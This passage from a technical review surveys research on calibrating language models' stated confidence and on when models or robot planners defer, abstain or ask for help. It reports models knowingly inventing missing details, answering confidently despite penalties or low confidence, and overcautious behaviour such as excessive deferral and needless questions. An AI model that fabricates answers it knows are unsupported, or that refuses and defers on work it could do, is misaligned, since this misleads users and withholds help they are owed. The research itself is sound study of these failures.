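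| Other sets, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other sets, calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The untrained model's ECE on the other sets was 0.40. Ordinary training increased it, while the calibration reward roughly halved it, to 0.21, which is still large. If all of that error were overstatement, the hypothetical agent in the section on decision theory would lose about 70% of what an unbiased signal saves. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

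Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues also found that weighting votes among several sampled answers by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote. Their main experiments did not include deferral. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

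### Training needs examples of low confidence

Another approach is to train a model to state, in a single answer, the confidence that repeated sampling would reveal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this in a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set a target confidence between 5% and 95%, and the model then trained on answers paired with these targets. The targets are based on an answer key, so they measure correctness and not just agreement between samples, and a wrong answer repeated ten times gets a target of 5%.

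The experiment failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, and nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95%. The model learned to state high confidence every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

A second run, outside the preregistered plan, kept all the questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. When the same targets were shuffled at random, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. But the trained model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers given 5% were right 22% of the time. Any threshold between the two would defer about half the questions and accept the rest with a 23% error rate. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The study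 covered one model and one training run, and did not test deferral. A probe on the unmodified model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.837.

Reward-based training is also less effective when a model rarely states low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three reasoning models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model states. If the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts, training has almost no chance to reward 40%, even when 40% would be accurate. The paper proves that the push towards or away from a confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it.

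After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, the reward from Damani and colleagues, its three most common confidence figures still made up two thirds of its responses on mathematics tests. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. Training did help, raising AUROC on the mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering after calibration training. Its method takes confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of a generated number, so training can adjust the confidence directly. On mathematics and code, this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared.

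CalibSFT, the remedy in the *Pitfalls* paper, adds a round of training before reinforcement learning, using examples whose confidence targets are spread evenly over the whole range. Each target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of the particular response, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%, so the average target over all responses is still 60%. The model learns confidence from every response but reasoning only from the correct ones, which avoids the filter that ruined the Gemma experiment.

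The paper tested five reward schemes with and without CalibSFT, using mathematics for all the training. It also measured how many questions the model could answer within a fixed error limit. Each table cell gives the result without CalibSFT first, then the result with it.

| Reward scheme | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | Answered at 10% error limit, mathematics | Answered at 20% error limit, other subjects |
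|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 31.4% → 62.6% | 0% → 20.3% |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 28.8% → 66.1% | 0% → 18.0% |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0% → 52.3% | 0% → 20.5% |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 1.6% → 33.3% | 0% → 22.8% |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0% → 49.2% | 0% → 16.8% |

The paper set each threshold with the exact upper bound described in the section on conformal prediction, at 95% confidence. A result of 0% means that no threshold passed and the system deferred every question. A signal that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have let the models answer 82.0% of questions in mathematics and 54.5% in other subjects. Even with CalibSFT, the models answered less than half as many questions outside mathematics as that signal would have allowed. The paper chose the thresholds for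 other subjects using labelled questions from those subjects, so the test does not show that a threshold chosen on mathematics would hold elsewhere.

The paper also tested deferral to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash, on mathematics questions only. The threshold could lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points compared with deferring every question. CalibSFT reduced the share of deferred questions from 45.9% to 39.2% for RLCR and from 82.9% to 33.3% for DCPO.

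## Tests of whether models act on their own confidence

A program can compare a model's confidence with a threshold and decide whether to defer. Alternatively, the prompt can describe what is at stake and leave the decision to the model. The second approach needs no extra code, but it works only if the model's decisions follow its confidence and reflect how serious an error would be. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models tend to abstain more when they are less confident. They respond less to the stated consequences of an error, and this response depends heavily on how the prompt presents the choice.

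### Penalties that barely change behaviour

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test in which the prompt gives a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty set. The quiz rule from the section on decision theory puts the best confidence threshold for answering at 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. Ten models gave answers and stated their confidence on very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

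Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But abstention hardly changed either, and instructing models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's decisions with those of the optimal rule, applied to the model's stated confidence. To make scores comparable across penalties, they divided the points by 1 plus the penalty, so at a penalty of 10 a right answer is worth 0.09 and a wrong one −0.91. The table gives HLE results for four of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The "self-judged loss" is how far the model's decisions fall short of the optimal ones, assuming its stated confidence is accurate.

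| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Self-judged loss | Score, model decides | Score, rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.474 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 0.816 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Poor calibration was therefore also part of the problem. Expected calibration error (ECE) on HLE ranged from 0.474 to 0.846, so the rule let through many confident wrong answers.

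Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know they are uncertain but fail to act on it. That describes GPT-5-nano fairly well, since it stated about 51% confidence on average but kept answering when it needed at least 91%. The rule probably brought its score close to 0 by making it abstain on nearly everything. Qwen3-Next's decisions, by contrast, were almost optimal given its stated confidence, and it lost points mainly because that confidence was far too high.

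On the science questions, where calibration was much better, imposing the rule at high penalties brought four models' scores to 0 or slightly above, the highest being 0.007. The possible gain was small, since a right answer adds at most 0.09 at these penalties. On school mathematics the rule changed little, though it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. That model stated 81% confidence on average although nearly all its answers were right, so the rule discarded correct answers.

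### Implicit thresholds

RiskEval measures whether decisions respond to a stated penalty. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the confidence at which models switch from deferring to acting when the prompt states no penalties. They gave eight models scenarios based on real human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan and which of two films a viewer rated higher. In most conditions, the prompt included a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then decided in a second turn whether to act on it or defer to a person.

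Every model deferred less as the accuracy figure rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's deferral rates and found the accuracy at which it would defer half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so by the fitted line they would defer most cases even if the rule of thumb were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

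The experiment also gives an indirect measure of the models' estimates of their own accuracy. If a model defers 30% of cases both when the prompt gives no accuracy figure and when it gives a figure of 90%, the model's implied estimate of its own accuracy is 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some toxic-comment cases. The method assumes that removing the figure affects deferral only through the model's estimate of its own accuracy, but a model might also defer more often because the prompt contains less information.

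DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told models that the penalty for acting on a wrong answer was 4 times the penalty for deferring, so models should act only when an answer is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted a decision as correct if the model acted when the rule of thumb's accuracy was above 75% or deferred when it was below.

| Correct decisions | No cost stated | Cost stated | Reasoning only | Reasoning and cost stated |
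|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither reasoning nor a stated cost helped much without the other, because the model needed the cost as an input to the calculation and reasoning to carry it out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because it always does some reasoning, even at its lowest setting.

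Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of deferring. The trained model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases, including film choices, which were not in its training data.

This shows that a model can learn the decision rule and apply it in a new domain, but not that it can judge its own chance of being right, because the prompt supplied that number. When the researchers removed it, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, typically 75% to 85%. That guess is good enough at many cost ratios. At a ratio of 50, for instance, the threshold is 98%, so any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to deferral. But at a ratio of 4, where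 the decision depends on the exact figure, only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct.

### What stated confidence predicts

The best evidence that models use their own confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. In GPT-4o, the recalibrated token probability from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. However, the abstentions were not well targeted. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

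To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. They computed the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred one. The direction may therefore reflect a preference for the abstention option itself as well as confidence in the answer.

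They also instructed models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose but did not follow it closely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of 46%, although the instruction called for it to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model that followed the instruction would have had almost no reason to abstain.

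A later paper by the first author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tests what a model's stated confidence measures. The model first answers a question and rates its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, it is shown its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or replies "I don't know". The confidence rating can then be scored both on how well it predicts whether the answer is right and on how well it predicts whether the model commits.

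Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, a model's stated confidence predicted its decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The pattern for stated confidence was just as strong in reasoning models.

This gap alone proves little, because confidence would perfectly predict the decisions of any model that commits whenever its confidence is above 70%, however well or badly that confidence tracks the truth. Kumaran therefore took four models that answer without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but had no consistent relation to correctness (0.49), so stated confidence and the decision share something other than accuracy.

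Kumaran interprets this as a readiness to commit, but a persistent misjudgement would produce the same result. If a model wrongly treats an answer as likely to be correct, that error can raise both its confidence rating and its tendency to commit to the answer. Under either interpretation, agreement between a model's stated confidence and its behaviour is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B support the link to commitment. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so that part causally affects the decision.

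In every combination of model and question set, models still abstained more often on wrong answers than on correct ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Announced rewards for abstaining

*I-CALM* gives abstention a positive score, whereas in RiskEval it earned nothing. The standard prompt states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. It also includes a request for a confidence figure and a list of five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the model has to give its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

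The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time. The threshold column gives the confidence above which answering earns more points on average than abstaining.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
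| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

The hundredfold penalty had no visible effect, in line with RiskEval. The hundredfold reward for abstaining did change behaviour, but not enough to maximize points. Abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so GPT-5 mini should have abstained every time, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The model apparently becomes more cautious in general when abstaining is rewarded, without working out the confidence threshold that the reward implies.

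Removing other parts of the prompt also changed how often GPT-5 mini answered. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and its error rate on the questions it answered rose from 36% to 43%. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25%. Its error rate fell to 26%, but it also withheld many more right answers.

Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had even less predictable results. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. A developer who moves such a prompt from one model to another could end up with a system that answers almost nothing.

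### Questions that have no answer

The tests so far use questions with known answers, where a model should abstain because it might be wrong. Other questions are ones no model can answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, outdated information or missing details. A response counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

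The 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, recognized that they should abstain on nearly all the questions in a set about things nobody knows, but on almost none of the medical cases with missing information. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention on average. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

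*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent a problem as unsolvable but do not state this in their answers. This resembles the "know but do not act" reading of RiskEval, but the evidence is stronger because it comes from the models' internal states rather than their stated confidence.

Training is one likely reason models fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after each stage of its training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. As the previous section explained, a reward that counts only right answers never favours abstaining over guessing. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

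### Why the studies disagree about prompting

Stating a penalty had almost no effect in RiskEval, but in the experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, stating a cost raised GPT-5-mini's correct decisions by 11 points at the same level of reasoning. Both studies included GPT-5-mini, so the choice of models can't explain the different results. The contrast is even clearer for GPT-5-nano, which deferred readily in the experiment with human decisions, where its implicit threshold was 91%, but kept answering questions at about 51% confidence in RiskEval. Deferral behaviour evidently depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, though DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe it as a property of the model.

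One difference between the two tests is where the probability comes from. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju put an accuracy figure in the prompt, so the model only had to combine two given numbers. In RiskEval, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right, work out the threshold from the penalty, and compare the two. The results without the accuracy figure suggest that models find the estimate the hardest of these steps.

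The studies also differ in how they ask for the decision. RiskEval requires the answer, the confidence and the decision in a single response, and its prompt includes the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words", which may itself discourage abstaining. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ask about deferral in a separate turn, after the prediction. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a 2025 experiment with multiple-choice questions that supports the explanation that the form of the request matters. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, although not optimally. They made better decisions when the decision was posed alone, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

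The experiments also differ in what happens when a model abstains. Abstaining scores 0 points in RiskEval and 0.4 in *I-CALM*, while in the other two experiments it brings in a person or a more knowledgeable model. In their free-choice prompt, Kumaran and colleagues also warn the model that some questions may have no correct option, although every question had one. A model may well abstain more when the prompt presents abstaining as a way to get help or avoid a trick question.

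Some of the positive results also depend on which prompts and models were selected. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. Their results show that confidence guides abstention in models that can be prompted to abstain, which is compatible with RiskEval's finding that many prompts don't get models to abstain.

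A similar account can explain the effect of reasoning, which helped when the prompt contained all the numbers for a calculation and hurt when information was missing and the model had to notice the gap and stop. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to penalties for wrong answers, since RiskEval included several reasoning models. The studies differ in many ways at once, so they don't show how much each difference contributes.

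### The model's choice or a threshold in code

*I-CALM* compares letting a model choose which questions to answer with applying a confidence threshold in outside code. For each model, the researchers counted how many questions it chose to answer with the full prompt. To simulate the threshold, they then took the same number of answers with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | Questions answered | Errors among answers, outside threshold | Errors among answers, model decides |
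|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The margins of error are about 1 percentage point, so the threshold was better for GPT-5 mini, the model's own choice was better for Llama, and the two were about equal for Gemini. A model's decision can therefore contain information that its stated confidence lacks. But because the comparison holds the number of answers fixed, it does not show the main advantage of a threshold, which is that a developer can adjust it to suit any error cost. The hundredfold penalty in the prompt, by contrast, did not change GPT-5 mini's behaviour.

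Training the model to decide does not easily remove this limitation. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one study in which decisions remained insensitive to the threshold after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt. In another study, by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it. Models trained for one penalty each did better than an outside threshold when that penalty was high. This approach could suit an application with a fixed, high penalty for errors, but any change in the penalty would require another model. The basic difficulty, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), is that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right point but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

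A threshold applied outside the model has the same difficulty, since HLE scores were negative with the rule imposed. Its advantage is that the developer can see the confidence figures and correct them with labelled examples. Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty in RiskEval, so the developer can probably collect it once and apply different penalties later.

For most systems, it is therefore safer to have the model supply an answer and a confidence signal, and to have code decide whether to accept the answer. An indication from the model that it should abstain is still worth using as a second reason to defer, particularly when it reports missing information, because a confidence threshold alone may accept an answer based on invented details. The second check changes which answers the system accepts, so the developer should set the threshold on labelled cases that have gone through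 both checks.

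## Robot experiments with language model planners

Robots are a demanding test of systems in which code, rather than the model, decides when to defer, because a wrong decision to go ahead leads to a physical action. KnowNo, the conformal system that asks a person unless only one next step remains, met its planning targets on real robots. It needed a lot of help to do so, and a person had to step in during 92% of the trials in its tabletop experiment. Later studies measured how many such questions were unnecessary and how often the robot was wrong when it didn't ask.

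### Scoring steps by letter

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question and keeps the options whose letters have probabilities that pass a conformal cut-off. The prompt for writing the options includes a few worked examples from other scenes, and the program shuffles the options before the model chooses among them. If several options pass, the program turns them into a question for the person, such as whether they like peanut butter. Separate software handles vision and movement.

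Ren and colleagues label each candidate step with a letter and use the letter's probability, because a sentence's probability falls as the sentence gets longer. If someone asks for "a handful of" bowls, for example, a step that names three bowls would score lower than one that names two, even if the model otherwise rated both as equally plausible.

The experiment used a simulation where a robot arm moves coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name ("receptacle"), the number of objects ("a few") or the position ("next to"). Each method of scoring the options used the same conformal calibration with a target of 85%, so a poorer method leads to more requests for help.

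| What was vague | Help rate, letters | Help rate, sentence probability | Help rate, sentence probability adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Position | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Multiple-choice letters did best in all three settings. Adjusting the sentence probability for length brought no improvement, though it should have if length were the only problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice question also gets more accurate confidence from the model.

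### Trials on physical robots

In the tabletop experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to the tastes of a simulated person who likes healthy food. The researchers gave the model only some of the person's preferences. For example, they might tell it that the person likes corn and dislikes pretzels, and it would have to place a carrot and a doughnut. In the kitchen experiment, a mobile robot fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. Some instructions were ambiguous and some were potentially unsafe.

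The comparison method, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate. It adds options to a set, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a chosen level. The researchers set that level so that Simple Set's plans would succeed as often as KnowNo's. A plan succeeds if the steps are right, and a task succeeds if the robot also carries them out.

| Experiment and method | Target | Plans | Tasks | Help |
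|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Tabletop, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Tabletop, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | none |

On the tabletop, KnowNo came within one percentage point of its target success rate, and asking for help nearly doubled task success, but only 4 of the 50 trials ran without human help. Because the sample is small, with 37 successes in 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

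With Simple Set at a level of 75%, the same as KnowNo's target, the robot asked for help on 87% of steps. Using the model's raw probabilities would therefore have made the robot too cautious. KnowNo's conformal cut-off corrected for this and avoided some of the questions.

In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, which met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee does not cover execution, and the kitchen robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. Multiplying 87% by 86% gives 75%, close to the observed 76%. Completing 85% of tasks with the same arm would require the planner to be right about 99% of the time, so the robot would have to ask many more questions. On the tabletop, the gap between correct plans and completed tasks was small because the arm failed only once in 50 trials.

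A third experiment used two fixed arms, each able to reach only part of the table. All the instructions were ambiguous, so the planner had to work out which arm to use. KnowNo's plans succeeded on 84% of tasks, with help on 92% of tasks. In ten physical trials, it succeeded nine times and requested help nine times.

The researchers also made the trials easier than they would be in a household. A program drew the calibration and test scenarios from the same lists of objects and instructions, which guaranteed exchangeability. They kept apart toy foods that the vision system confused, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, and put clear tape on the doughnut and the waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them. For some of the hardest kitchen tasks, such as putting a bowl in the microwave, the robot followed a scripted movement and had the objects' locations in advance.

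One of the published kitchen examples shows that the success rate can include lucky guesses. A person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers to choose from. KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. The person did want that, so the case counts as a success without help. But nothing in the instruction pointed to the top drawer, and Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have chosen the wrong one with the same confidence.

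### Needless questions and wrong actions

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) adds two measures to success and help rates, which can't distinguish a robot that asks at the right moments from one that asks at random and is sometimes lucky. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the planner asks for help. The over-step rate is the share of wrong choices among the cases where the planner is certain enough to act without asking.

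Their own planner reasons before it chooses. To prepare it, they gave a language model 400 tasks in which people had marked the valid options, and had it explain in writing why those options were valid. For a new task, the program retrieves the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model then explains which options fit the instruction and are safe. In the direct version, it then lists the valid options. In the conformal version, the program reads the probability the model gives each option's letter after the explanation and applies a calibrated cut-off, as KnowNo does.

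The main test used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 written kitchen tasks, with no robot carrying them out. Many of the tasks involved hazards, such as plastic trays in ovens. A task counts as a success if the planner's list contains what the user wanted. Prompt Set, a simpler baseline, has the model list the plausible options after seeing a few examples. The two conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

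| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate | Wrong alone, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 8% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 13% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 8% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1% |

KnowNo asked on half of the tasks that needed no question, yet it was wrong in 35.3% of the cases where it acted without asking. Because it asked on 77.5% of all tasks, these errors occurred on only about 8% of tasks (35.3% of the remaining 22.5%). The last column of the table gives this percentage for each method.

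Help rates are high partly because most tasks in this benchmark call for a question. Even the best planner, which never asked needlessly, asked on 67.5% of tasks. KnowNo's overall help rate was only 10 percentage points higher, but many of its questions were on tasks that didn't need one.

Reasoning made the conformal planner much more useful, cutting its over-ask rate from 51.3% to 6.4% and its over-step rate from 35.3% to 21.6%. But the planner also acted alone more often, so its wrong solo actions stayed at about 8% of all tasks. This is unsurprising because the planners with and without reasoning were calibrated to the same overall miss rate.

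### Direct prediction or a guarantee

The direct version beat the conformal version on every measure in the table except the help rate, as it asked for help slightly more often. Part of the difference comes from the conformal version's 85% target, which allows it to miss in 15% of cases. Its cut-off is set to use most of that allowance. A stricter target would raise its success rate but also add options to its lists.

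The other part comes from the kind of question the model answers. Letter probabilities indicate which single option is most likely to be correct. If two drinks would fit the instruction equally well, the model must split its probability between them or favour one arbitrarily. The direct version avoids this by letting the model name both. Liang and colleagues tried a conformal method that scores whole combinations of valid options, but it produced overly cautious sets.

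They present the choice as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee of success. The direct version does not let a developer choose a success rate in advance, but the developer can still measure it. The planner failed on 7 of 200 tasks, so by the exact bound from the section on conformal prediction, its true failure rate is at most about 6.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound requires that the planner was fixed before the test and that new tasks are like the tested ones, and conformal calibration relies on similar conditions. The lack of a conformal guarantee is therefore a smaller drawback than it may seem for developers who can accept whatever rate they measure. However, a developer who needs 99% success and measures 96.5% cannot raise the rate by tightening a cut-off.

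Neither kind of assurance applies when conditions change. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on three sets of tasks that differed from the calibration data, again using GPT-4 Turbo.

| Tasks | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help rate | Direct: success | Direct: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as calibration | 83.0% | 72.0% | 99.5% | 68.5% |
| Only unambiguous | 95.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 1.0% |
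| Only ambiguous | 93.5% | 85.5% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| New objects and instructions | 85.0% | 61.0% | 92.0% | 65.0% |

KnowNo stayed at or above its 85% target on all three. With the older GPT-3.5, it fell to 80% on the new objects, but that set has only 100 tasks, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The direct planner's performance dropped more on new objects, from one failure in 200 tasks to eight in 100, but its success rate was still higher.

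These tests are mild. KnowNo did better on both the unambiguous and the ambiguous set than on the usual mixture. That could not happen if only the proportion of ambiguous tasks had changed, so the new sets must have been easier in some other way. The tests also leave out the conformal version of introspective planning, so they don't show whether its cut-off would still work if conditions changed.

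On a harder set made up entirely of safety-critical tasks, KnowNo's success held at 83%, while four prompting methods without calibration dropped to between 45% and 55%. But 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% of the direct planner's lists. A cut-off low enough to keep the right answer also kept many unsafe options, which the person then had to reject.

### Training a planner to need less help

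Researchers normally apply conformal prediction after training, when the model's probabilities are already fixed. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) instead took the prediction sets into account during training. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, in a simulated grid of coloured keys, balls and boxes. A typical mission was to put the yellow ball next to the red key. At each step the planner chose among six actions, such as turning left, going forward or picking something up. The target was to complete 95% of missions.

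Before training, the model was confidently wrong so often that the cut-off had to allow all six actions into every prediction set. The planner therefore asked for help at every step, and its 100% coverage did not show that the model could identify the correct action.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for wrong actions that would still make it into the prediction set. If p is the probability of the correct action, r that of its strongest rival and δ the current cut-off, the loss for one step is

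−ln p + λ × max(0, r − δ),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term applies only if p is at least δ, so that the correct action is already in the set. With a cut-off of 0.10, a correct action at 0.70 and a rival at 0.20, the penalty is 0.10 before weighting. It disappears once the rival drops to 0.10. If the correct action itself is below the cut-off, the model first has to learn to be right. The actual training uses a smooth version of this on-off condition and recalculates the cut-off at intervals as the model changes.

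The order matters. When the planner was trained with an earlier loss function, which was designed for image classifiers and penalized large sets from the start, its help rate never fell below 100%. Wang and colleagues explain that when a model gives a wrong action a probability near 1, small changes to the model barely alter that loss, so the gradient is too small to guide training.

| Model and missions | Steps with help | Missions without any help | Missions completed |
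|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, familiar | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, familiar | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| CoFineLLM, familiar | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, unfamiliar | 11.7% | 58.9% | 95.1% |
| CoFineLLM, unfamiliar | 6.0% | 71.7% | 98.1% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model the task. The conformal penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions. A person still had to help at least once in half of the familiar missions, because a low help rate per step adds up over a long plan.

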